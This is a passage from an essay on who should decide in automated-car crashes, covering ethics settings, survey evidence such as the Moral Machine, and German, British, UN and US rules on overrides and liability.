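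Nyholm finds it harder to say which people are responsible. In a privately owned automated car, the traveller sets the goal and the company determines how the car pursues it. He suggests asking who can stop the car, whose preferences about driving style it follows, who is best placed to monitor it, and who understands roughly how it works. For a Level 5 car, the answer to most of these questions is the company. After the first fatal Tesla Autopilot crash, in 2016, Tesla could say that its customer was always in control and responsible, but a company couldn't say that if its customers had no driving role.

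de Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, replies that gaps can remain when several people are involved without any obvious shared collaboration. The Waymo that passed a school bus in Austin is a good example. A remote agent gave the car a wrong answer, but other people had designed the question, the camera view and the training. Each could point to someone else.

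That objection shows that responsibility can be hard to divide, not that nobody has any. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by deciding in advance who will be held responsible. The German commission says that accountability shifts from the motorist to manufacturers, operators and the public bodies that decide on infrastructure, policy and law, and that liability rules have to reflect this.

### Reflexes and rules

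Moving the decision out of the car could even increase human control. One of the experts in the study by Milford and colleagues said that a human driver's response in a crash is "just a reflex" and not a real decision. But engineers can spend months on a rule, the public can argue about it, and a regulator can reject it. Another expert said that changing how people drive near a school might take 40 years, while a software update reaches every vehicle the next day. Federal regulators wanted Teslas to stop rolling through stop signs, and one update was enough to achieve this, though regulators have never managed to stop human drivers from doing the same.

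Some of the experts disliked the uniformity this would bring, because human drivers would each decide differently. For a pedestrian, that variety mostly means that her safety depends on which driver she meets. A uniform rule could be worse for her if it always put pedestrians at slightly more risk, but someone could discover that bias and correct it.

This case for rules depends on people knowing what the rules are. The German commission wanted guidance on programming to be made public and reviewed by an independent body. Automation has moved these decisions to people who have time to think, but at present companies choose most of the rules themselves and publish little about them.

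A driver who kills someone in a panic may deserve sympathy, but an engineer who writes the car's rules in advance can't plead panic. One expert told Milford's team that a programmed response has "intent" behind it. The German commission concluded that courts judge drivers afterwards and in light of special circumstances, so their judgments can't readily be turned into general rules made beforehand. In its view, nobody can program a choice between one life and another in a way that is ethically beyond question.

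The objection is convincing against rules that pick victims, such as "hit the one person rather than the five", but less so against rules that lower everyone's risk. The commission itself forbids offsetting victims against one another but says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The reasoning of Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin suggests a way to distinguish the two kinds of rule. If a rule makes passengers, cyclists and pedestrians all safer than they were with human drivers, each group has a reason to accept it in advance, and the company needs no excuse for adopting it. But the company has no excuse for a rule that protects its customers by making cycling more dangerous.

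Even under a good rule, some people will die in ways that the rule's designers foresaw. The company will have to defend the rule to the families of the dead, and it can't say that nobody had time to think about the decision.

### What survives, and at which level?

No one has a right to decide about other people's risk, but an adult does have a right to accept more danger to spare someone else, as long as that choice endangers no other passenger. Full automation violates this right only if the car gives people who would make that choice no way to express it.

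The right to a human decision still exists under full automation, but it doesn't entitle anyone to a human driver. Instead, everyone on the road, pedestrians as much as passengers, is entitled to cars that respond to the right reasons and are controlled by people who understand the cars and will answer for them.

This also applies at Level 4, inside the operational design domain. A robotaxi passenger in Austin today has no more say in a sudden emergency than a Level 5 passenger would. Even at Level 3, the system has to deal with anything urgent before it hands over, so a person who is reading loses the split-second decision too.

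The levels do differ in how easily people can keep control. Waymo and California's regulator could deal with the closed-lane incidents by taking the cars off freeways. The maker of a Level 5 car couldn't restrict it like that without turning it into a Level 4 car.

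## Could people keep the decision by setting the car's priorities in advance?

People could keep part of the decision through an ethics setting, a choice made before a trip about whose safety the car should favour in an unavoidable crash. The old woman in Millar's tunnel problem could set her car to kill her instead of the child. But a setting that lets owners accept more danger could also let them put more danger on other people, and if most owners did that, nearly everyone could end up less safe.

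### A dial from altruist to egoist

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, propose a dial with three positions. In altruist mode, the car always sacrifices its passengers to save other people, and in egoist mode it always sacrifices other people to save its passengers. In impartial mode, every life counts equally, so the car minimises the number of deaths. If the number would be the same either way, it follows a default or chooses at random.

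The dial affects what the car does only when a passenger's life is at stake. If the car must hit either several pedestrians or one bystander, it hits the bystander in every mode.

Real crashes involve probabilities, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a continuous dial. The passenger gives her own life a weight *x* between 0 and 1, and other people's lives get 1 − *x*. Suppose swerving endangers only the passenger and driving on endangers only a pedestrian. The car multiplies each weight by the probability of death and takes the path with the lower score:

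| Weight on passenger's life | Chance that swerving kills the passenger | Chance that driving on kills the pedestrian | Score for swerving | Score for driving on | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.36 | Swerves |
| 0.6 | 50% | 70% | 0.30 | 0.28 | Drives on |
| 0.95 | 10% | 100% | 0.095 | 0.05 | Drives on |
| 0.99 | 2% | 100% | 0.0198 | 0.01 | Drives on |

An impartial car would swerve in all four cases. In the last one, the selfish car kills a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 2% risk. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law would accept such extreme settings and leave it to each legal system to limit how selfish a setting can be.

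Even with the dial, engineers rather than the passenger would choose whether the car minimises the total risk or the highest individual risk. Contissa and colleagues prefer minimising the total risk. Suppose driving on gives one pedestrian a 90% chance of dying, while swerving gives each of three bystanders a 60% chance. A car that minimises the total risk drives on, while one that minimises the highest individual risk swerves. Someone who didn't know which of the four people they would be has a 22.5% chance of dying if the car drives on and a 45% chance if it swerves.

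The dial also has to change how the car's software makes decisions. A planner with explicit weights, like the one Geisslinger and colleagues built, could use the passenger's number directly. A neural network trained on recorded driving has no such number to set, so engineers would have to train it to respond to the dial and then test whether it did.

### Who would be liable for the setting

A driver who kills a pedestrian to save her own life may be able to plead necessity, a defence for people who cause harm to escape a serious danger they didn't create. A programmer is in no danger, so it is doubtful whether the defence would cover him. As IEET's *Here's a Terrible Idea* explains, if a manufacturer's car swerves into one person to save five, the company has killed someone, but if the car drives on, people can blame the company for ignoring five deaths it could have prevented.

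Contissa and colleagues think the dial would ease this problem by making the passenger responsible. Her own life is at stake, so the legal defense of necessity might excuse her, as it would a driver. She might still owe compensation, and an insurer could charge her more for an egoist setting. The manufacturer would share liability if it built a dial that allowed illegal choices.

The argument is weakest on timing, because necessity usually requires a present danger and there is none when someone sets the dial in her driveway. Contissa and colleagues accept that choosing in advance removes the legal distinction between letting a car drive on and making it swerve. A court might well decide that an advance choice also removes the excuse for selfishness.

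### Why everyone might choose the selfish setting

The philosophers Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that governments should require the same impartial setting in every car. They think letting people choose their own settings would create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. Bracanović quotes their rule in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* as "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

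Suppose Anna and Ben each choose a setting, and their cars may one day meet in an unavoidable crash. The numbers are invented and show each person's risk of death in arbitrary units:

| | Ben's car is impartial | Ben's car is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna's car is impartial** | Anna 1, Ben 1 | Anna 3, Ben 0.5 |
| **Anna's car is selfish** | Anna 0.5, Ben 3 | Anna 2, Ben 2 |

If Ben's car is impartial, Anna can cut her risk from 1 to 0.5 by choosing the selfish setting. If Ben's car is selfish, she can cut it from 3 to 2. So the selfish setting is safer for her whatever Ben does, and the same is true for him. They both choose it, and each faces a risk of 2 instead of the 1 they would have faced if both had chosen the impartial setting.

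Anna and Ben couldn't solve the problem by agreeing to use the impartial setting, because each would still gain by breaking the agreement. Gogoll and Müller expect even people who start with the impartial setting to switch once they see others taking advantage of them. Making the impartial setting mandatory prevents this by removing the choice, and makes both Anna and Ben safer.

A charge could have the same effect without a ban. Suppose insurers charge extra for the selfish setting, and Anna and Ben dislike the charge as much as 1.5 extra units of risk. The selfish setting is now as bad for Anna as 2 units of risk instead of 0.5 if Ben is impartial, and 3.5 instead of 2 if he isn't. The impartial setting is better for her either way. But a rich owner might pay the charge without much thought, and then safety on the road would partly depend on money.

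The game also leaves out pedestrians. Anna and Ben can at least protect themselves from each other's selfishness by being selfish too, but pedestrians can't, because they have no dial to set.

### Approving of one car and buying another

There is some evidence that people think like Anna and Ben. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, ran six online surveys with 1,928 Americans in all, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. These were the main results:

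| Study and sample | What participants considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (182 people) | Sacrificing one passenger rather than killing ten pedestrians | 76% thought it more moral |
| 2 (451) | Sacrificing the passenger to save only one pedestrian | 23% approved |
| 3 (259) | Buying a car, while imagining a family member on board | Median likelihood of 19 out of 100 if it minimised deaths, 50 if it protected passengers |
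| 4 (267) | Sharing out 100 points among ways of programming a car | A car that would kill its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 for morality, 50 as a car for others and 33 as a car to buy |
| 5 (376) | A law requiring such sacrifices | Average support below the midpoint in every scenario |
| 6 (393) | Buying a car whose crash rule the government had set | Median likelihood of 21, against 59 without regulation |

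Participants approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more people, and were happy for others to have them, but were less keen to buy one themselves. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that making an impartial setting mandatory could lead to more deaths, because people might put off buying cars that would be safer overall. They also warned that these attitudes came from the start of a public debate and might not last.

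The scenarios probably exaggerated the reluctance. People had to imagine a car that would certainly kill them, whereas a real buyer would compare small differences in an already small risk. A family that accepts a slightly less safe car because it is cheaper might not care much about a setting that matters once in many lifetimes.

### The case for letting people choose

Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022), in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, turned Bonnefon's worry into an argument for personal settings. They surveyed 186 people in the UK and 346 in Japan, telling them that driverless cars would cut accidents by 90% to 94%. Participants then chose which car they would rather buy:

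| | UK | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Saves the most people | 45.7% | 24.6% |
| Saves pedestrians | 23.4% | 56.9% |
| Saves its occupants | 23.4% | 15.6% |
| Saves its occupants, when buyers imagine a young relative often riding in it | 57% | 40.2% |

The first three rows weaken Gogoll and Müller's argument, because most people with a free choice didn't choose selfishly, but the last row partly supports it. A dial that people can change before each trip would let parents choose egoist mode whenever their children were on board, and many probably would. When participants instead imagined a young relative who often walked, half of the British and 74.3% of the Japanese preferred the car that saves pedestrians. So most participants seem to have been protecting particular people rather than applying a principle.

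Before hearing about crash settings, 74% of the British participants said they were likely to buy a driverless car. That share fell to 47% if every car had to protect its occupants. In Japan, willingness fell from 82% to 60% even when the mandatory setting was the most popular one, which was to save pedestrians.

Takaguchi and colleagues conclude that a personal setting would lead to the most sales. Their comparison is not quite fair, because the first question didn't mention a choice of settings, and some people may have lost interest only because they had since read about cars killing people. In a better comparison from the same data, about 77% of the British participants were likely to buy a car with at least one of the three settings, compared with the 47% who would buy one that had to protect its occupants.

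If those answers predicted sales, the gap would make a large difference to road deaths. Suppose human drivers cause 100 deaths a year in a town, and replacing them all with automated cars would cut this to ten. If 47% of cars were automated, about 58 people would die each year. At 77%, about 31 would. The extra sales would save about 27 lives a year, more than any crash rule could, because the automated cars would cause fewer than eight of the 31 deaths.

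This is a strong argument for allowing choice at first, but it depends on people doing what they said they would in the survey. It also assumes that they buy cars, and someone who hails a robotaxi may never ask about its crash rule. Takaguchi and colleagues suggest that governments could allow personal settings during the transition and require a single setting once most human-driven cars have gone.

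Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory settings and thinks cars should have no rules for choosing one life over another. He argues that a selfish owner uses other people merely as a means to her own survival, and that a government that requires cars to sacrifice the few for the many also uses the few merely as a means. He compares mandatory settings to killing one healthy patient so that doctors can use his organs to save five others. Even if that practice saved lives at first, it might make people afraid of hospitals.

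But as Gerdes pointed out, a car without such a rule will still do something in an unavoidable crash. The hospital comparison is also inexact, because the healthy patient was in no danger until the doctors chose him, whereas everyone who uses the roads is already at risk. A good crash rule could reduce that risk for all of them.

### Whose lives do people want cars to save?

The largest experiment on crash decisions is the Moral Machine, a website launched in 2016. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Each session showed 13 crashes in which a car had to kill one of two groups, and users clicked on the outcome they preferred. The groups differed in features such as number, age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were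 crossing legally.

The strongest preferences were for saving people over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than old ones. An ethics setting would mainly offer a choice between pedestrians and passengers, and users only slightly favoured pedestrians.

Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries that had at least 100 participants and found three clusters:

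- **Western:** North America and much of Europe.
- **Eastern:** places such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The preference for saving the young was much weaker here.
- **Southern:** Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. Users here had a stronger preference for saving young people, women and fit people, and a weaker one for saving humans over pets.

The clusters are a reason to doubt that one setting would suit the whole world, though each country could still choose its own. The result also depends on the question asked. Most of Takaguchi's Japanese participants wanted cars to save pedestrians, while Awad and colleagues found that this preference was weak and about equally strong in all three clusters.

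The Moral Machine's users chose to take part, so they aren't a representative sample of their countries' populations. The scenarios specified exactly who would die, which is information no car could have. Users also had no way to answer that a feature such as age shouldn't matter.

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how people answer when equal treatment is an option. They randomly divided 2,352 people in the US and UK into two groups. One group had to choose whom to save, as in the Moral Machine, and 87.7% of them chose women over men. The other group could also choose equal treatment, and 97.9% of them wanted cars to treat men and women equally. About 80% also wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally. The main exception was the number of lives at stake, where most people still wanted to save more lives.

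The Moral Machine team replied that the wording had made equality attractive. Two of the options used the word "kill" for what the car would do to a group, while the equality option described the car only as treating their lives equally. The team pointed out that one could also describe the equality option as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had already tried a more neutral version with 843 Americans, and 92.6% of them still wanted cars to ignore gender. But by the Moral Machine team's count, support for equality fell by at least 16 percentage points on half the questions.

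The team also had unpublished data from 585,531 users who set sliders to show how much each feature should matter. These users could choose equality by setting a slider to the middle. Most still favoured the young, but they wanted cars to ignore social status, although their earlier choices had favoured high-status people. The website had initially placed each slider according to the user's earlier answers, which may have kept some users from changing their minds.

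Both methods therefore suggest that people want cars to save more lives and to ignore wealth and status, but they give different results on age. A regulator who wanted to follow public opinion on children would first have to decide which question to ask, and Germany's ethics commission has ruled out using age anyway.

### Do people want a machine to decide at all?

Participants in the Moral Machine judged what the car should do, not who should decide. Bigman and Gray (2018) studied the question of who should decide more directly in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*. They told some of their 242 North American participants that a human driver would make the life-and-death decisions in a new car model, and told the rest that a computer program would. Participants rated how acceptable this was on a five-point scale, and the average was 4.33 for the human driver and 2.80 for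 the program.

In further studies, people also objected to machines making medical and military decisions, even when the outcome was good. They objected less if the machine only gave advice and a person made the final decision. Stressing the machine's expertise also reduced objections, but only when its advantage was very obvious.

That is good evidence that people want a human involved, but not that they want the human to drive. The driving study didn't say that people had written and approved the program's rules, or that the program would crash less often. Some of the experts Milford and colleagues interviewed made this distinction. One said a human had to approve either the rule or the action. Another preferred that the user be able to take over at any time. Two others said they would prefer the machine to a human driver if they could know how it made its decisions. An ethics setting would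 satisfy the first expert but not the second.

*I don't like things where I do not have control* (2025) asks about control more directly. After each of six scenes, participants chose an action corresponding to a level of autonomy from 0 to 3, then rated how confident and comfortable they felt. Asking about specific scenes is better than asking for a general opinion, because someone might let a car park itself but want to take over near a school. The study still doesn't separate wanting control in ordinary driving from wanting to choose who gets hurt.

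A more useful survey would let people choose between an override, a personal setting and a public rule, and tell them that they would rarely have time to use the override. Many people who say they want to keep control may be imagining an emergency that lasts long enough to think.

### How far to trust the answers

Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, defend experiments on technology that doesn't exist yet, including their own work on cars. They argue that if researchers wait until a technology is common, it may be too late to change it, but acknowledge that people may fail to predict how they would behave in an unfamiliar future.

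People may not understand the technology they are asked about. In one experiment from *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, a 2025 study, 59% of the 269 participants said they had experience with fully self-driving vehicles. No Level 5 car exists, so they must have meant something else, perhaps robotaxis or Level 2 systems that they had to supervise.

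Virtual reality can make the choice feel more immediate. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017), participants drove a virtual car towards people on a mountain road and could save them by driving off a cliff. About half consistently did so to save just one person. In Bonnefon's survey, only 23% approved of a car that sacrificed its passenger for one pedestrian. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a 2025 review, suggests that such simulations could give engineers more reliable data than written questions. They probably capture quick reactions better, but people may be more willing to sacrifice themselves when they are in no real danger.

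### Which half of the dial?

Even a perfect survey couldn't establish a right to an ethics setting, because a majority can be morally wrong, as Bracanović says of mandatory settings. If 90% of owners wanted egoist mode, pedestrians would still have a claim not to bear the extra danger. An owner would also have a claim to use altruist mode, even if only 1% of owners wanted it. Surveys are more useful for predicting whether people will accept a rule. *Goodness behind a wheel* (2026) notes that some researchers therefore want to combine public opinion with expert judgement.

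The two halves of the dial therefore need different justifications. Adults have a right to accept more danger for someone else's sake, which justifies the altruist half, at least when they travel alone. This half also avoids Anna and Ben's problem, because neither can gain by making the other less safe. A manufacturer could offer it as easily at Level 4 as at Level 5, and a robotaxi company could put it in its app.

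Moving the dial towards egoist increases the danger to people who haven't agreed to it. The best argument for allowing this is that it might persuade more people to give up driving. If an automated car set to favor its owner somewhat still endangered pedestrians less than a human driver does, pedestrians might have reason to accept it for a while. A government that allowed it would need to limit how much weight owners could give their own safety, and check that pedestrians were safer.

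## Whom does the law let decide?

The law mostly lets companies decide how an automated car drives, within limits that governments set. A person using a Level 3 feature can usually take over, but a passenger at Level 4 can at most make the car stop. Germany has the most detailed rules, including some for unavoidable crashes, while the United States has no national safety standard for automated driving.

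### What Germany's ethics commission recommended

Germany's ethics commission set out 20 rules in its 2017 report. Under the first, technological development follows the principle of personal autonomy, meaning people are free to act and responsible for what they do. In another, the commission asks lawmakers to balance the greatest possible freedom of choice against other people's freedom and safety. Neither rule gives anyone a right to drive or to overrule a car. The commission also thought introducing automated cars might be ethically required if they reduced harm.

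The commission wanted it always to be clear who is responsible for control when a person still shares the driving. It also wanted cars designed so that they almost never have to hand control to the person abruptly in an emergency.

The commission ruled out choosing victims by age or other personal features, and offsetting one victim against another, but its members had trouble applying the ban on offsetting. They thought that programming cars to minimise the number of victims could be justified if it reduced every road user's risk equally. The commission also thought it might be permissible for a car about to hit three people to swerve and hit only one or two, but recorded that its experts disagreed.

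### What German law requires in an unavoidable crash

Parliament built on this report in the Autonomous Driving Act of 2021, the first comprehensive national law for Level 4 cars. *Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service, lists what such a car must be able to do. It needs an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the car can't avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics such as age.

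The number of people in danger isn't a personal characteristic, though. The Act neither forbids nor requires a car to hit one person to save five. Parliament left out the commission's ban on offsetting victims against one another, so engineers have to look for an answer in constitutional law, and lawyers disagree about what that answer is.

The government was more definite about passengers. A Mercedes-Benz representative had suggested that the company's automated cars would put their occupants first. Germany's detailed rules, in Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), prohibit this. If a car can save its occupants only by endangering other people's lives, it may not treat protecting those people as less important than protecting its occupants.

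This "Mercedes rule" seems to prohibit the egoist half of the ethics dial from the previous section. Whether the altruist half is legal is less clear. The rule doesn't stop a car from endangering its owner to protect a pedestrian, but the same ordinance requires the car to give top priority to everyone's safety, including the occupants'. A manufacturer that wanted to offer an altruist setting would probably need a court or regulator to decide whether it is allowed.

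The rule may also be hard to enforce. In the earlier example, path A had the lower total risk but put most of it on the cyclist, while path B split the risk equally. A company that chose path A could say that it was minimising total risk, not favouring its customer. To check that claim, a regulator would have to know how the software scores risks. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport gave the Federal Motor Transport Authority, which approves the cars, the power to demand access to their software and algorithms. That access would reveal how hand-written code weights each person's risk, but probably not how a neural network has learned to weight it.

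### Who can stop a German car, and who can drive it

German law requires a Level 3 system to let the driver override it or switch it off at any time. At Level 4, the occupants can also switch off the driving function at any time, but the law doesn't entitle them to steer. The car then brings itself to a stop in a minimal risk condition.

The Act gives more power to a technical supervisor, a person outside the car who can shut down its driving function and approve manoeuvres. Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the lane and the car could pass it only by crossing a solid line. The process works like this:

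1. The car stops in a minimal risk condition, because continuing would break a traffic rule.
2. It sends the supervisor data about the scene and proposes possible manoeuvres.
3. The supervisor approves one or specifies another.
4. The car checks a manoeuvre that the supervisor has specified, and must refuse it if it would endanger anyone.

The supervisor can therefore always stop the car, but can't make it do anything it assesses as dangerous. A car without conventional controls may leave the minimal risk condition only when the supervisor tells it to, so a passenger who has stopped it can't start it again.

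The car must also stop if it loses its radio connection. A Level 5 car might be technically able to drive through a valley with no mobile coverage, but under these rules it would have to pull over. It would also have to stay inside an operating area approved by the authorities. Germany has no rules yet for a driverless car that goes wherever its owner likes.

The ordinance requires every such vehicle to have some means of manual driving, mainly so that staff can move it. A person may drive it at walking pace by remote control from up to six metres away, but driving it any faster requires a driver's seat.

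European Union rules limit takeovers further. Manufacturers can get EU approval for Level 4 vehicles only in small series of up to 1,500 a year. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, a dual-mode vehicle approved in this way may switch between automated and manual driving only when stationary. SAE International's standard, by contrast, would let a car hand over control gradually in the middle of a bend. Under the EU rules, a passenger who saw a ladder coming loose on the lorry ahead couldn't take the wheel until the car had stopped.

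### The hijacked-aircraft ruling

The legal dispute over numbers goes back to a case about aircraft. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed the Aviation Security Act, which let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a plane if someone was going to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop it. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down this power on 15 February 2006.

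The court held that shooting down innocent passengers and crew would violate their right to life and their human dignity, even if they would probably die soon anyway, because the state would be using their deaths as a means of saving others. It also rejected as unrealistic the idea that people consent to being shot down when they board a plane. Its objection based on dignity didn't apply to a plane with only the attackers on board.

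Most German legal scholars conclude that the state may never offset one life against another, and that this rule also applies to cars. In their view, a car programmed to swerve into one person to save five would treat that person the same way the passengers on the plane would have been treated. The legal scholar Iris Eisenberger has reached a similar conclusion for Austria.

Other scholars think the comparison fails. A pilot who shoots down an airliner deliberately kills particular people, and their deaths are almost certain. A car's software compares uncertain risks, and its engineers, who don't want to hit anyone, write the rules before anyone knows who will be in danger.

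The Aviation Security Act weakens the argument from timing. Parliament passed that law in advance too, when nobody knew who would be on a hijacked plane and who would be on the ground beneath it, and the court still struck it down. The difference between a deliberate killing and a small risk is more convincing, because the state already accepts risks to life when it sets speed limits. The ruling is therefore a strong objection to a law that requires cars to steer into one person to save five, but a much weaker one to software that chooses between paths A and B.

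### A duty to allow safer cars

A different legal argument starts from Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life. The article restricts killing by the state, but the European Court of Human Rights has held that it also requires governments to take reasonable steps against dangers to life that they know about or should know about, including road traffic. In *Smiljanić v. Croatia* (2021), the court found a violation because the authorities had failed to deal effectively with a repeat traffic offender, who then killed someone while driving drunk.

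The argument for automated cars also appeals to a government's duty to protect life. Human error contributes to most road deaths. If automated cars would prevent many of these deaths, banning the cars would leave people exposed to a danger the government could reduce, so its duty favours allowing them.

The conclusion depends on the cars being safer. It is also limited, because Article 2 doesn't oblige governments to remove every danger and leaves them considerable freedom to choose how to protect people. A government might do as much good with lower speed limits or better crossings. If an automated system turned out to be dangerous, the same duty would favour restricting it, much as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways.

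Some scholars argue that Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows, or even requires, cars to save the greater number, because the Convention has no equivalent of the German constitution's absolute guarantee of dignity. Eisenberger reads it as forbidding a rule that cars must kill the fewest people. Article 2 protects people's lives whether a person or a machine is driving, and neither reading gives the person in the car a right to decide.

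### How the Vienna Convention stopped requiring a human driver

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic sets common rules for most of Europe and many other countries. It requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. Taken literally, this requirement would rule out an empty robotaxi.

The member countries changed this in two steps. A 2016 amendment accepted systems that influence how a vehicle drives, provided they met UN vehicle regulations or the driver could override them or switch them off. It still assumed there was a driver. Article 34 bis, in force since 14 July 2022, treats the requirement for a driver as satisfied while a vehicle is using an automated driving system that complies with the country's own technical rules and its laws on operation.

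Article 34 bis applies only within the country whose rules the vehicle meets, so a driverless car that is legal in Germany isn't automatically legal in France. It also doesn't require an override. Each country can insist on a steering wheel or allow cars without one.

### The United Nations rules of 2026

The countries in the UN's vehicle-standards forum approved common rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. They held two votes because the forum administers two treaties with different members.

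One vote established a global technical regulation, which countries use as a template for their own laws. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), which reproduces the meeting records, lists the United States, China, the EU, Japan and the UK among those in favour, and Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia as abstaining. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country in that treaty is expected to start bringing the rules into national law, but may decline if it gives its reasons in writing.

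The other vote approved UN Regulation No. 185, which isn't in force yet but will bind the countries that apply it. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes a forum official who expects it to take effect in January 2027.

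The technical requirements are the same in both. A manufacturer must have an audited safety management system, show that its tests and simulations are credible, record safety data in the car and keep monitoring its cars after sale, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). It must also present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the driving system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The rules cover Level 3 and above.

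The UN rules don't appear to give passengers a general right to override the system. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, says manufacturers must guard against foreseeable misuse, for example by disabling the manual controls while the system is driving. If that summary is right, the draft treats a passenger grabbing the wheel as a hazard that manufacturers should design against.

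The rules are different for people who have a role in the driving. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle security software company AUTOCRYPT, describes separate requirements for features that rely on a fallback user and features that don't. Features that rely on a fallback user must check that the person is ready before handing over the driving. The forum also amended about 90 older regulations, partly so that they could apply to vehicles without driver's controls.

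### Britain's user-in-charge

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 distinguishes journeys by whether anyone in the car has to be ready to drive. A user-in-charge is someone in a position to control the car while an authorised feature drives it. On a "no-user-in-charge" journey, nobody on board has that role, and a licensed operator is responsible for overseeing the vehicle.

If a car runs a red light while driving itself, the user-in-charge isn't guilty of the traffic offence. The regulator can instead take action against the authorised self-driving entity, the company responsible for how the car drives. It can fine the company, order it to correct the problem, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation. Managers can also be prosecuted if the company hides or misstates safety information.

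The user-in-charge still has a driver's other duties, such as having insurance and making sure children wear seatbelts. The car may issue a "transition demand", which gives the person a set period to take control. The immunity ends when that period ends, whether or not the person has taken over.

This resembles Level 3, but the Act doesn't use SAE's levels. A Level 4 motorway feature could also have a user-in-charge if somebody had to drive after the exit. The Act makes a person's legal position depend on their role, which addresses one of the criticisms of the SAE levels described earlier.

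Ministers must set safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Much of the Act needs detailed regulations before it can work, and the government has aimed to implement it fully in the second half of 2027. In June 2025 it brought forward permits for small driverless taxi and bus services, with the first pilots planned for spring 2026.

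### The United States: who is the driver?

In the United States, the federal government regulates how manufacturers build vehicles, while the states regulate driving, licensing and most liability. About half the states had laws on automated vehicles by the end of 2024.

Several US states treat the automated driving system as the driver. In Florida, the system counts as the vehicle's operator whenever it is engaged, whether or not a person is on board, so a passenger doesn't commit an offence when the car speeds. But software can't pay a fine, so somebody else has to answer for the violation. In 2017, Texas made the owner of the automated driving system the operator under traffic law. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

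Federal law raises a different problem for Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. In 2016 NHTSA told Google that it would treat a self-driving system as the "driver" in its vehicle standards if no human occupant could drive. But the brake standard required a foot-operated control, which a computer could not use as the standard required, so Google would need an exemption or a change to the rule.

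In 2022, NHTSA revised its crash-protection standards so that vehicles without manual controls could meet them, but it didn't waive the standards on brakes, lights and other equipment. In September 2025, it announced plans to revise several more standards, including those on windscreen wipers and gear selection.

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so Tesla doesn't need NHTSA's approval before selling a car that meets every applicable standard. To sell one that doesn't, it would need an exemption, and the usual kind has been limited to 2,500 vehicles a year. These rules determine whether Tesla may leave out the steering wheel, but they don't address whether a passenger should be able to override the car, and they include no test of how well it drives.

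### Who pays after a crash?

German law prioritises victims by making the keeper of a vehicle, usually its owner, liable for harm it causes even if nobody was at fault or the software failed. Victims can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. At Level 3, the law also presumes that the driver was at fault unless they show that they took proper care. The car records when the system was driving and when it signalled the driver to take over. A technical supervisor is liable only if they negligently or intentionally fail in their duties.

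The insurer may then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The Research Services of the German Bundestag see the division of costs between insurers and manufacturers as one of the main unsettled problems. Britain has a similar law, passed in 2018, under which the insurer pays the victim of a crash caused by a car that was driving itself and can then claim from whoever was responsible.

American victims have no equivalent national scheme. They generally have to prove negligence or a defective product under state law, and courts may divide the blame. In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible and the driver two-thirds responsible for a fatal 2019 crash that happened while the driver was using Autopilot.

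In criminal cases, individuals have fared worse than companies. Prosecutors in Arizona decided in 2019 that Uber wasn't criminally liable for Elaine Herzberg's death. The operator of the test car that hit her pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. A Level 4 car with an empty driver's seat would have no operator inside to prosecute.

### Does any law give the occupant a right to decide?

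The position in December 2026 is roughly this:

| | Person ready to take over | Passenger with no driving role |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Can override the system or switch it off at any time | Can make the car stop |
| UN rules | Takes over once the system has checked that they are ready | No general right to take over |
| Britain | Must take over after a transition demand | No general right to take over |
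| United States | No national rule | No national right to take over |

Germany comes closest to recognising a right. Its Level 3 cars must let the driver override the system, and its Level 4 cars must let passengers stop the car. But these are design requirements, and neither lets anyone choose whose life the car should protect. The Mercedes rule prevents manufacturers from offering passengers priority over people outside the car.

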